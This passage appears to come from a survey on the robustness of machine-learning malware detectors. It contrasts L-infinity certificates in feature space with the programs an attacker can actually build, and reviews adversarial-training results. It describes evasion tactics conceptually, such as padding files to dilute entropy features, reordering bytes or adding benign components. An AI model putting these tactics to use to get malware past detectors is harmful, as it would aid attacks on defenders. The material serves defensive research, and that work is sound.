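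Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. In the linear model from the previous section, the edit changes the margin by Σ wᵢδᵢ + Σ wᵢηᵢ, and the second sum can be positive or negative. If the attacker started from the most benign-looking vector that the feature constraints allow, a real program can't look more benign than that vector and will often look less benign. Pierazzi and colleagues note that when φ has no inverse or derivative, an attacker generally can't calculate the exact effect of η in advance and has to search through transformations. For images, η is zero because an attacker can change one pixel without changing any other.

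### What a feature-space attack implies about programs

Pierazzi and colleagues connect the space of programs to the space of feature vectors with two theorems. Both use a set of constraints Ω on the change δ to the feature vector. Ω follows from the constraints Γ on programs. Every valid edit to a program produces a δ that satisfies Ω, but a δ that satisfies Ω may not correspond to any valid edit, because some limits on programs have no counterpart in the features.

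Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition. Suppose the detector correctly flags z, whose vector is x. Then

if some T satisfying Γ gives f(φ(T(z))) = benign, some δ satisfying Ω gives f(x + δ) = benign.

The proof sets δ = φ(T(z)) − x, the change the edit made to the feature vector. This δ satisfies Ω because the edit was valid, and the detector classifies x + δ as benign. So a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. Proving that no δ satisfying Ω produces a benign verdict therefore also proves that no valid edit does.

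The converse fails, since an evasive vector may belong to no program. Theorem 2 therefore adds a second condition. A problem-space attack exists if

- some δ* satisfying Ω gives f(x + δ*) = benign, and
- for every δ satisfying Ω, some T satisfying Γ gives φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The second condition describes an attacker who can make any allowed change to the vector without side effects. This is nearly true of attacks on images but usually not of attacks on programs. The condition is also stronger than existence requires, because one program with the vector x + δ* would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues chose the stronger condition because an attacker might not know which edit produces that program. They add that if the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can limit the search to those features.

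*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against network-intrusion detectors, adopts the four constraints and side-effect features. It credits the framework with explaining why success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real objects. That explanation holds only when Ω admits every change a valid edit can cause. If a researcher replaces Ω with a small epsilon-ball that leaves out some of those changes, the search may find no evasive vector even though an evasive program exists, which makes the measured success rate too low.

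### The reachable set

The reachable set of a program z contains the vectors of all the programs that the attacker can produce from it:

R(z) = { φ(T(z)) : T satisfies Γ }.

A certificate proves that the detector labels every vector in some set C malicious. It rules out evasion from z only if C contains all of R(z). If a reachable vector lies outside C, the certificate doesn't settle the verdict on that program, although the detector may still catch it. For an L-infinity certificate, C is the epsilon-ball around φ(z), so protection depends on the assumption, carried over from images, that every useful variant stays inside the ball. The other assumption carried over from images is that every vector in the ball corresponds to a program. If that is false, at worst the proof is harder to obtain.

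Gimenez and colleagues explain why this assumption is reasonable for some images but not for malware. A fraudulent email might carry a bank's logo, altered so that a spam filter fails to recognise it. The alteration has to be small because the recipient must still believe the logo is real. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program before it runs, so a large change has little downside for the attacker as long as the program works.

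An alternative definition of robustness replaces the L-infinity ball with an ordering of programs, in which z comes before z′ if the attacker can turn z into z′ using any number of the available transformations. A detector is robust if, whenever it classifies z as malicious, it also classifies every such z′ as malicious. Unlike local robustness, this definition applies to all programs instead of a single input, and it does not count a change from a benign verdict to a malicious one as a failure.

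Rullo describes the same goal for a single malware sample. The evasion set contains the sample's working variants that the detector classifies as benign, and evasion is impossible when that set is empty. A failed attack does not prove that the set is empty, because no fixed number of attempts is guaranteed to find an evasive variant whenever one exists.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues instead define robustness as the probability that a detector resists an attacker using a stated list of transformations. Their attacker is a program that learns by trial and error, receiving a reward of 1 if it evades the detector within a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise. They prove that the detector resists with probability p exactly when the best possible strategy earns an average reward of 1 − p. This follows almost directly from how they define the reward, and it gives an exact value of p only if someone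 finds that strategy. In practice, they estimate p by training a new attacker and testing it on files held back from training. The estimate is too high if the trained attacker falls short of the best possible one.

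## Where the epsilon-ball and behaviour-preserving changes disagree

The epsilon-ball around a program's vector is usually a different set from the program's reachable set. A robustness test on the ball can therefore mislead in two ways:

- False assurance: the detector labels every vector in the ball malicious, but it labels a working variant outside the ball benign.
- False alarm: the detector labels some vector in the ball benign, but no working variant of the program has such a vector.

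Here, a false alarm is an error in the robustness test, whereas the earlier false alarms were cases where a detector flagged a benign file. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) give an example of each mismatch in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Inserting many instructions that do nothing moves a program's vector a long way without changing its malicious function. Removing a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF may break the malware, even though it barely moves the vector.

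False assurance lets malware through, while a false alarm can lead a defender to reject a sound detector or retrain it against inputs it will never receive.

### An example with three features

An invented detector shows both errors. It computes

score = 0.2a + 2.0h − 0.5d − 1

and labels a file malicious if the score is positive. Here a is the number of imported functions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and h is the share of the file's bytes that lie in high-entropy regions. The flag d is 1 if the file has a certain component common in benign software, and 0 otherwise. A malicious file with a = 0.10, h = 0.80 and d = 0 scores 0.02 + 1.60 − 0 − 1 = 0.62.

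The absolute values of the weights add up to 2.7, so by the exact test for linear models, the worst vector in the ball scores 0.62 − 2.7ε. The file is therefore certified for every ε up to about 0.23, nearly a quarter of each feature's range.

Suppose someone doubles the size of the file by adding low-entropy content that the program never uses. The program behaves as before. The number of high-entropy bytes stays the same, but their share of the file falls to 0.40, and the score falls to 0.02 + 0.80 − 1 = −0.18, so the detector classifies the file as benign. The certificate is still correct, but it doesn't cover the new feature vector, which is 0.40 away from the old one. Less padding would also work, because a file that grows by a factor k has a score of 1.6/k − 0.98, which reaches zero when k is about 1.63.

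For the false alarm, change the weight of d from −0.5 to −7, and suppose that the program cannot work with the component that d records. Every working variant then has d = 0. The original file still scores 0.62, but at ε = 0.1 the lowest score in the ball is

0.62 − 0.1 × (0.2 + 2.0 + 7) = −0.30,

so the test fails. The vector with that score is (0, 0.70, 0.10), a file with a tenth of a component. With d held at 0, the lowest score is 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40, and the verdict is stable.

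The test also gives false assurance about the same detector. The doubled file has d = 0, so it still scores −0.18 and evades detection. At ε = 0.1, the test fails because of an impossible file and misses the doubled file. At ε = 0.05, the lowest score in the ball is 0.16, so the test passes even though the doubled file evades detection.

### How common false alarms are

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard feature-space attack on a random forest malware detector, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The attack altered the feature vectors of the 1,308 malicious Windows programs in the test set that the detector had caught. It changed the verdict on 52% of them, but none of the altered vectors met the conditions that the researchers had identified for real files. These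 conditions fixed the values of 88 features and required 7 relations between features to hold.

The detector was still vulnerable. For 39.3% of the files, a search that accounted for the conditions found vectors that met them and changed the verdict. These vectors are better evidence of a weakness, although they may still not correspond to any program.

Simonetto and colleagues measured distance with L2, so their figures are not failure rates for an L-infinity ball. They also capped the size of each change, with the stated aim of keeping the altered examples imperceptible. Malware does not need to be imperceptible in this sense, so the 39.3% may understate what the same search would find without the cap.

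The share of false alarms varied widely between applications. Against a neural network that detects botnet traffic, an attack designed for images changed every verdict but never produced a valid vector. Against a random forest that detects phishing addresses, the standard attack changed 11.25% of verdicts, and about three-quarters of those changes were valid.

Robustness checks on image classifiers also produce false alarms, but for another reason. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) count a counterexample as false if an expert would accept the network's new label, as with a scrawled digit that could be a 0 or a 6. They used α,β-CROWN to find 695 counterexamples for one digit classifier at ε = 0.03. A vote among nine other networks marked 48 as false. After checking by hand, the researchers reclassified 13 of those as real errors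 and 44 of the others as false, for a total of 79, or about 11%. A person can judge these images by looking at them, but a malware counterexample may not correspond to any file that an analyst could examine.

### Why the two sets differ

A flag can be only 0 or 1. If ε is below 1, the only changes to the flag that the ball allows are to impossible values, and the ball excludes the one possible change, which is switching the flag. In a version of the three-feature detector where d has a weight of −0.7 and the attacker can add the component, the lowest score in the ball at ε = 0.2 is 0.04, so the test passes. But switching d to 1 lowers the score to −0.08, and the file evades detection. Counts have the same problem whenever ε is smaller than the step between consecutive counts.

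**Hashed features.** EMBER uses a standard hashing method in which each imported name adds 1 to its slot or subtracts 1 from it, so no program has a fractional value there. Slots for file sections can change by much more, because Anderson and Roth hash each section's name together with its size. A new section of 3,584 bytes changes its slot by 3,584.

A hashed entry is hard to set to a chosen value because nobody can easily work backwards from the value to a suitable name. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) looked for EMBER features that could be controlled in real files. Only 17 of the 2,351 remained after it discarded the hashed entries and then features that depended on several others. Hashed entries may still be easy to change, though, since adding any imported name will usually alter one. An epsilon-ball that lets every entry move slightly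 may exclude the resulting vector, yet it contains many vectors with fractional values.

**Features that move together.** Adding a writable section to a program raises both its writable-section count and its total section count, but the epsilon-ball also contains vectors in which one rises and the other falls. In Simonetto and colleagues' data, the number of import flags set to 1 cannot exceed the total number of imports, and the ball does not enforce this relation either. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) warns that attacks that limit each feature separately run a high risk of producing totally unrealistic examples.

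Ties of this kind quickly make possible vectors rare. Suppose three counts always change by the same amount, and each may move up or down by as much as 10. The box contains 21³ = 9,261 whole-number vectors, but only 21 of them are possible. The possible vectors can also fall into two separate regions, as in a diagram Pierazzi and colleagues use to illustrate their theory. A box that covers both regions also includes part of the gap between them.

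EMBER's byte fractions can fall when a file gains content. If a byte value makes up a fraction p of a file of n bytes, adding m bytes that don't contain that value changes the fraction to pn/(n + m). By adding enough content, an attacker can bring this as close to zero as they like without removing any original bytes. Gimenez and colleagues call such features fragile for this reason. Readable strings are hard to remove from a program, but an attacker can easily dilute the fraction of any one character by adding new strings.

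Adding bytes to a file also changes the byte shares together, but an L-infinity ball lets each share vary independently. Take a file in which all 256 byte values are equally common, and double its length by adding copies of one value. That value's share rises from about 0.4% to about 50.2%, while each of the other 255 shares falls to about 0.2%. The L-infinity distance is the largest of these changes, about 50 percentage points. A ball large enough to include the new file therefore also includes points where every share rises by that much at once, which would take the total far above 100%.

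**Unequal scales.** The size of a ball depends on the units of the features. In the original three-feature detector, measuring h as a percentage from 0 to 100 and dividing its weight by 100 changes the formula to 0.2a + 0.02h − 0.5d − 1 but leaves every file's score the same. The absolute values of the weights now add up to 0.72, so the largest certified ε rises from about 0.23 to 0.62/0.72, or about 0.86, although the detector has not improved. The new certificate covers changes of less than one percentage point in the high-entropy share, down from about 23.

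Robinette and colleagues set epsilon as a percentage of each feature's range, which avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the extreme values in the dataset. One unusually large file can widen a feature's range and so enlarge the ball for every other file. The same percentage change may also be easier for an attacker to make in one feature than in another.

### Byte sequences

Detectors that read raw bytes have no hashed entries or flags, but the ball fits them badly too. Consider a detector that reads only the first four bytes of a file:

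| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 200 | 30 | 250 |
| After one 0 is inserted at the front | 0 | 10 | 200 | 30 |
| Absolute difference | 10 | 190 | 170 | 220 |

Inserting one byte shifts every later byte by one place and pushes the last byte out of the window. In this example, the L-infinity distance is 220 on a scale of 255, although the file has grown by only one byte. The example shows only the arithmetic, because an insertion into a real program has to go where the file format permits it.

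A ball of radius 220 around the original would contain the shifted sequence, but also about 78% of all possible four-byte sequences. No useful detector could classify them all the same way. By comparison, the largest ε in Robinette and colleagues' image experiment was 3/255.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, make the general objection that such balls contain only sequences of one length and exclude even slightly misaligned copies. They also note that a ball includes sequences in which a byte has changed by a fraction such as 0.07, though bytes are whole numbers. They instead measure change by edit distance, which counts the insertion above as one edit to the file.

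Small numerical changes to bytes can alter a program's behaviour. Raff and colleagues observe that a byte's meaning depends on its context, since it may be part of an instruction or a piece of readable text. In Intel machine code, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal". Changing one to the other is the smallest possible step in L-infinity and would barely change a pixel's shade of grey, but it reverses a decision in the program.

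### Attackers do not need small changes

Better features could reduce some of these mismatches, but would not answer the wider criticism that evaders have no reason to keep their changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this case at length. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the L-infinity ball, co-wrote the paper.

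Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted may make only changes that a person cannot notice. Others may make any change that preserves the content, or may submit anything that looks unsuspicious, anything that carries a required payload, or anything at all. Malware authors belong to the payload group because they can use any program that does the intended harm. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that assumed small changes to a given input. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers needed their changes to be unnoticeable, and found no compelling example.

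Two of the defence papers concerned malware and limited how many entries of the feature vector an attacker could change. Gilmer and colleagues thought it implausible that malware authors would accept such a limit, since they care about the defender's features only when it helps them. They also questioned starting from a particular file in a dataset, as local robustness does, because a malware author can choose a different program or write a new one. The simplest attack is to submit unmodified malware and hope that the detector is wrong about it, which will sometimes work against any detector with errors on its test set. Certifying robustness around a file that the detector catches gives no protection against this attack.

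Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem, as an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues on handwritten digits shows. They tested what was then the best defence against L-infinity changes, a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the classifier failed on every image. A ball large enough to include the altered images would also have contained other digits, so requiring one label throughout it would have been wrong.

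In the three-feature example too, a ball needs ε = 0.4 to reach the doubled file, and it would then also contain an ordinary benign file with a = 0.10, h = 0.45 and d = 0. A detector that gave one verdict throughout that ball would misclassify one of the two programs.

Researchers still report distances in feature space. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adds random noise to groups of features and searches for the largest noise scale at which it can still certify a file's verdict, so each file has its own radius. The resulting classifier also outperformed a standard one on files altered by realistic transformations. This comparison is direct evidence about changed programs, but the radius is evidence about them only if their feature vectors fall within it.

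The size of a change can matter indirectly if it reflects the attacker's effort. Huang and colleagues defend a limit on edit distance partly because some attacks make one small edit after another, so a larger total change takes more work. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an imperfect detector can be useful if its features are hard to alter. But this argument supports a limit on the attacker's effort, which the largest change to any one feature does not measure. Doubling a file with inert content may take little effort and change h by 0.40, while removing one import may require the source code and change a by very little.

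### What the ball can measure

The ball's greatest advantage is that researchers can compute with it. A vector and a value of ε fully define a ball, while no complete list exists of the reachable set's members. Checking whether a neural network is robust throughout a ball is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but current verifiers easily solve the small malware benchmarks.

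A proof is also more lasting evidence of robustness than a failed attack. Gilmer and colleagues cite 18 proposed defences that had looked robust until researchers tried stronger searches for counterexamples. If a certificate is correct, no later search can find a counterexample inside its ball.

The ball also allows comparisons between models. Two laboratories can test different networks on the same files with the same ball, without agreeing on a list of program transformations or employing equally skilled attackers. The comparison is fair only if they express ε in the same units and let the same features change. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that such clear rules helped the field grow. They write that researchers originally hoped a solution to this easily measured toy problem would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions had not carried over. Goodfellow added in a note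 that small changes could still be worth studying as basic research into how neural networks fail.

For malware detectors, the most direct practical use of L-infinity robustness is to test sensitivity to small measurement differences, such as those that can arise when two programs extract features from the same file. EMBER, for instance, measures how entropy and byte values occur together by sliding a 2,048-byte window along the file in steps of 1,024 bytes. It counts the results in a 16-by-16 grid and converts the counts to fractions of the total. An extractor with a different step size would produce slightly different fractions for the same file, and a dependable detector should not change its verdict as a result.

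Here a small ball is justified in much the same way that sensor precision justified it for images. A defender could run both extractors on a large set of files, record how far they disagree on each feature, and set each εᵢ accordingly. A flag or hashed entry on which they always agree would get an εᵢ of zero. The box would still contain impossible combinations of feature values, so a failed test would need checking, but a pass would cover every disagreement no larger than those recorded. Certificates would be as useful for benign files as for malware in this test.

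## Whether training on feature changes protects against working attacks

An epsilon-ball certificate proves little about evasion, but training on modelled feature changes might still make a detector harder to evade. An attacker who edits a program and an algorithm that edits its feature vector may exploit the same weak features. If so, training on altered vectors that are easy to generate but correspond to no actual program could protect against working attacks. Several groups have tested this, and the results depend heavily on the detector's features and on how closely the training examples resemble an attacker's changes.

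### How the test works

The earliest experiments don't show whether this training protects against working attacks, because they used the same kind of feature change for training and testing. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) trained neural networks further on 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples, then tested them against the same feature-space attack. The extra training generally helped, but in some networks, using more altered samples raised the attack's success rate again, to as much as 79%.

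Tong and colleagues hardened one copy of a detector with a feature-space attack and another with a working (problem-space) attack, then tested both against the working attack. The second copy's result shows how much resistance is achievable, so if the first copy resists much less, the feature-space attack is a poor substitute for the working one.

Both copies went through the same form of adversarial training:

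1. Train the detector on ordinary files.
2. Run the chosen attack on malicious training files.
3. Add the resulting vectors to the training data, labelled malicious, and retrain.
4. Repeat until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds has passed.

### Results on malicious PDFs

Tong and colleagues used four detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF is a tree of objects. SL2013 uses 6,087 yes-or-no features to record which paths occur in that tree, and its successor Hidost uses 961. PDFRate uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata, such as its size and how many times certain keywords occur. They tested two versions of PDFRate, one with its real-valued features and one that records only whether each value is zero.

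The working attack, EvadeML, can insert, delete and swap objects in a PDF. It searches for a variant that the detector calls benign and that still behaves maliciously in a sandbox. The feature-space attack starts from the vector x₀ of a malicious file and looks for a vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

where f is the detector's score, higher for malware, and the second term is a penalty on the squared L2 distance. A smaller λ makes large changes cheaper and the modelled attacker stronger. With yes-or-no features, the squared distance is simply the number of features that changed. As with other flags, an L-infinity limit would allow either no possible change or every one.

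The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files on which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Original | Hardened on feature changes | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Training on feature changes helped the two detectors that use document structure a great deal, but 38 and 30 of the 100 files could still evade them, compared with 4 and 2 after training on EvadeML. A shortage of examples does not explain the gap, since the EvadeML training started from only 40 malicious files, while the feature-space attack could use all 5,586 in the training set.

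For real-valued PDFRate, training on the feature-space attack was an adequate substitute for training on working attacks. With 100 files, the difference between 100% and 96% is small enough to be chance. Tong and colleagues conclude that the choice of features matters, but they do not establish which property of PDFRate's features was responsible. More surprisingly, the yes-or-no version resisted EvadeML on every file without any adversarial training, so changing the feature mapping alone did as much as hardening.

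Training on feature changes also made the detectors catch noticeably less ordinary malware at false-alarm rates below about 1%, where a practical detector has to operate. They still separated ordinary malware from benign files well overall, with an area under the ROC curve of about 99% or more. Training on EvadeML caused little or no loss of detection at those low false-alarm rates.

### Conserved features

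Tong and colleagues then told the feature-space attack which features are conserved, meaning that an attacker cannot change such a feature on its own without breaking the malicious function. For example, if a PDF uses a script to attack its reader, the path to the script is conserved. An automated procedure identified 8 such features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate.

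Repeating the feature-space training with these features held at their original values raised the share of files that resisted EvadeML from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. It also reversed much of the loss in ordinary detection.

Training against a more restricted attacker gives a stronger detector, probably because the unrestricted attack can lower the score by deleting the features of the malicious payload. The detector is then trained to label features that describe a harmless document as malicious. With the payload's features fixed, the attack has to disguise a file that still carries the payload, as EvadeML does. In Pierazzi and colleagues' terms, fixing the conserved features removes many impossible changes from Ω, the set of allowed feature changes. It can also remove some possible ones, because two of the other working attacks that Tong and colleagues tried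 got around conserved features.

A poor choice of features to fix can make a detector less robust. When the researchers fixed only the features related to JavaScript, which an expert would probably pick first, SL2013 resisted attack on all 100 files, but Hidost resisted on only 53%, down from 70% with no features fixed.

Ordinary statistical methods do not identify conserved features either. The researchers trained a linear version of SL2013 that kept only the 8 features most useful for telling malware from benign files. Only 3 of the 8 were conserved, and the detector was easy to evade. Many features that correlate with malware reflect careless mistakes, such as leaving out the document's author, that an attacker can easily correct.

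A detector also cannot rely on conserved features alone. A detector that used only SL2013's 8 conserved features resisted EvadeML on every file, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-alarm rate of 4%.

### Other working attacks on the same detectors

So far, training on the working attack looks like the best option where it is practical. Tong and colleagues tested the hardened detectors against five other attacks and found a serious weakness.

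The MalGAN attack adds features from benign files to malware. Detectors hardened on EvadeML had 0% resistance to it in most cases. Detectors hardened on feature changes that left conserved features fixed had 100% resistance in all three cases where the researchers could test them. Reverse Mimicry, which puts a malicious payload into a benign document, also defeated most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors. A third attack exploited a bug in the software that extracts PDFRate's features. Real-valued PDFRate resisted it 30% of the time after training on EvadeML and 100% of the time after training on feature changes.

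The detectors seem to have learned to recognise the particular kind of file that EvadeML produces. The feature-space attack is not tied to any editing tool, so its examples cover more ways of changing a file.

The MalGAN result deserves less weight than the others because the study never built PDFs from MalGAN's output. It counted MalGAN as a working attack because adding objects to a PDF is easy, but this is another attack on feature vectors, so the test favours detectors trained on such attacks. Reverse Mimicry and the attack on the extraction bug did use real files. Holding conserved features fixed did not fully protect against Reverse Mimicry, because some of its scripts lay on paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not record, and training cannot make a detector react to something its feature mapping discards.

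These experiments are only indirect evidence about an L-infinity ball and Windows programs. They concern PDFs, and their attack model uses an L2 penalty instead of confining changes to a ball. Tong and colleagues also define conserved features only for yes-or-no features. Many features of executables are counts or fractions, and for these it is harder to say what an edit must leave unchanged to keep the program working.

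### Results on Windows programs

Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. The working attack, AIMED, edits program files and checks in a sandbox that they still run.

They retrained the detector on altered versions of 1,500 malicious programs, using four attacks in turn. Three were feature-space attacks:

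- PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard attack from image research, repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, within a distance limit. A random forest has no gradient to follow, so the researchers computed the changes on a neural network that performed equally well.
- MoEvA2 searches for altered vectors that obey known rules about the features, such as the limit on import flags in Simonetto and colleagues' data.
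- U-MoEvA2 is the same search without the rules.

The fourth was AIMED itself. The last column of the table shows the share of malicious programs that the detector still caught after AIMED changed them.

| Source of training examples | Examples that obey the rules | Accuracy on ordinary files | Accuracy on AIMED's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
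| U-MoEvA2 | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

None of the feature-space attacks helped when used for training. The small differences among the first four rows could be due to chance, since the test used only about a thousand malicious files. Raising the number of feature-space examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference either.

The MoEvA2 row shows that removing impossible feature vectors is not enough to protect against working attacks. All the MoEvA2 examples obeyed the known rules for Windows files, but training on them did not make the detector more robust. Holding a few features constant had worked for PDFs, where it forced the modelled attacker to disguise a file that kept its payload. The Windows rules had no comparable effect.

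### Direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the feature vectors. For each program, they compared the change u made by AIMED with the change v made by a feature-space attack, using the cosine similarity

u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This measure is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.39 for all three feature-space attacks. The attacks also changed different features. PGD altered almost every feature it was allowed to, and the two searches altered mainly the byte frequencies. AIMED altered byte frequencies and many of the features that describe imported functions.

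The size of a change is measured here as the distance between the original and altered vectors, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest benign file that the detector classified correctly. The feature-space attacks averaged 0.01 or 0.02 on this scale. AIMED averaged 42.26, which means that it moved vectors, on average, about 42 times the distance to the nearest such file.

The average for AIMED may depend on a few extreme files. The published table gives a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, but MoEvA2's few thousand distances average 0.02 and cannot vary that much. The two entries are probably swapped, in which case the larger figure belongs to AIMED.

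Raising PGD's distance limit above 0.1 did not solve the problem, because the attack's examples moved no further from the originals. A higher limit allows larger changes, but they are unnecessary if the attack can succeed with small ones.

The same study found the opposite for botnet traffic, which comes from computers that an attacker controls remotely. The researchers trained neural networks on examples from either PGD or FENCE, an attack that keeps the traffic features consistent with one another. They treated FENCE as realistic because its vectors can be turned back into traffic. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on FENCE's examples for three botnet datasets.

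| Dataset | Before hardening | Hardened with PGD | Hardened with FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |

None of PGD's examples obeyed the known constraints on traffic, yet training on them protected the detector as well as training on FENCE's. The two attacks moved the feature vectors in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97, and in the Neris data both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A vector that real traffic could not produce can therefore be a good training example if it exposes the weakness that a real attacker would use.

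FENCE is itself a gradient attack on feature vectors, with extra steps to keep the features consistent, so it is not very surprising that it resembles PGD. Attacks that edit files have less reason to resemble it. The explanation based on direction and size also comes from comparing a few applications. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would change the direction of the training examples while keeping everything else the same.

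Feature-space training is tempting even when its benefits are uncertain, because its examples can be much faster to produce. PGD took 0.002 seconds per malware example, while AIMED, which edits real programs, took 45.3 seconds. Making 1,500 examples one at a time would therefore take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. MoEvA2, whose feature changes obey the rules, took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED, and training on its examples brought no protection.

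### Training on feasible changes without building each program

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues shortened training by modelling feasible program changes directly in the detector's input. Their detector, a component of a commercial antivirus product, reads sandbox reports. Their attacker, a learning algorithm, adds and replaces report entries only in ways they judged a working program could reproduce. Editing the reports took about 45 hours, whereas they estimated that one full training session would take about seven years if they built and ran a new program after every change.

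They argue that this gives defenders an advantage, because an attacker must produce working malware, while a defender needs only the inputs that working malware could generate.

The table gives the share of malicious reports that evaded the detector. The average report had about 1,000 entries, so both limits on the number of changes are generous.

| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on ordinary files |
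|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Feasible changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training had little effect on evasion, as in the Windows experiment, while training on feasible changes almost eliminated it. Each test used a newly trained attacker, which is harder to resist than reused attack examples.

The comparison still favours training on the feasible changes, because the attacker had the same list of changes that the detector had trained on. The test also used altered reports, and the researchers did not build a working program for each one, though they checked by hand that a few modified programs behaved as intended. If some of the listed changes would break malware in practice, the detector has trained against more than it needs to, and if the list omits changes that would help an attacker, the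 0% is too optimistic.

### A direct test of L-infinity training

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, ran the test closest to the epsilon-ball. Their detector turns Windows programs into images and classifies them with a network pretrained on photographs. Because malware changes over time, they retrain the detector each month on 500 recent labelled files as well as older data. They tested it on malware from August to December 2024.

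They hardened some versions with PGD inside an L-infinity ball of radius ε = 2/255 or 8/255. They hardened others on programs altered by MalGuise, which rewrites parts of a program's control flow while preserving its behaviour. Then they tested every version against both attacks. The table shows results for five of the nine versions, averaged over the five months and over false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

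| Detector | Evaded by L-infinity changes, ε = 8/255 | Evaded by rewritten programs | Ordinary malware caught | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| L-infinity, ε = 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Rewritten recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
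| Rewritten recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

L-infinity training worked well against L-infinity changes of the size used in training. The version trained at ε = 2/255 let through 3.2% of images altered within that limit, compared with 100% before hardening. It let through 75.9% when the changes were four times as large.

Training on feature changes gave no reliable protection against rewritten programs. MalGuise succeeded on 10.2% to 15.0% of files against the six L-infinity versions, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. The undefended detector's figure had a month-to-month standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points, so the 10.2% result is not good evidence of an improvement. Training at ε = 8/255 also lowered the detection rate on ordinary malware by 13 percentage points.

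Training on rewritten recent malware more than halved MalGuise's success and barely reduced detection of ordinary malware. Adding rewritten versions of older malware lowered the attack's success slightly further, but the detector then missed most ordinary malware. Li and colleagues think this happened because MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so examples made from older malware do not represent the recent files well.

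Both versions trained on rewritten programs failed completely against L-infinity changes. An evader who has to supply a working program can exploit that failure only if some working program produces the altered image, and the experiment did not look for one. A defender who judged the detectors by their L-infinity results would have rejected the versions that best resisted actual changed programs.

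These results come from one attack on one type of detector, so they cannot show whether training on feature changes protects malware detectors in general. The undefended detector was already hard to evade with MalGuise, although the same attack succeeded on more than 90% of the test malware against MalConv, the raw-byte network. The experiment also used only malware that all nine versions detected before the attack. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes files that some versions missed, and in some months it left fewer than 100 files at the strictest false-alarm rate.

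### Limits of training on working attacks

Training on a working attack can also make other detectors more resistant to it. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Bauer and colleagues (2023) reduced one attack's success rate against raw-byte detectors from 90% to 5% in their best case. Training on a lower-effort version of an attack usually improved resistance to the full version, and training on some types of attack improved resistance to other types.

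Computation remains an obstacle because both training and testing need many altered programs. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, developed measures that could identify the most robust detector in a group using about 20–50% of the usual computation.

How far protection carries over depends partly on how varied the training examples are. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android malware detectors using two attacks that add code from benign apps. APG, from Pierazzi and colleagues, selects additions separately for each app. The other attack, also called REPLICANT, learns a general strategy by trial and error. After 15 rounds of training, the average attack success rates were as follows.

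| Training examples from | Success of APG | Success of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

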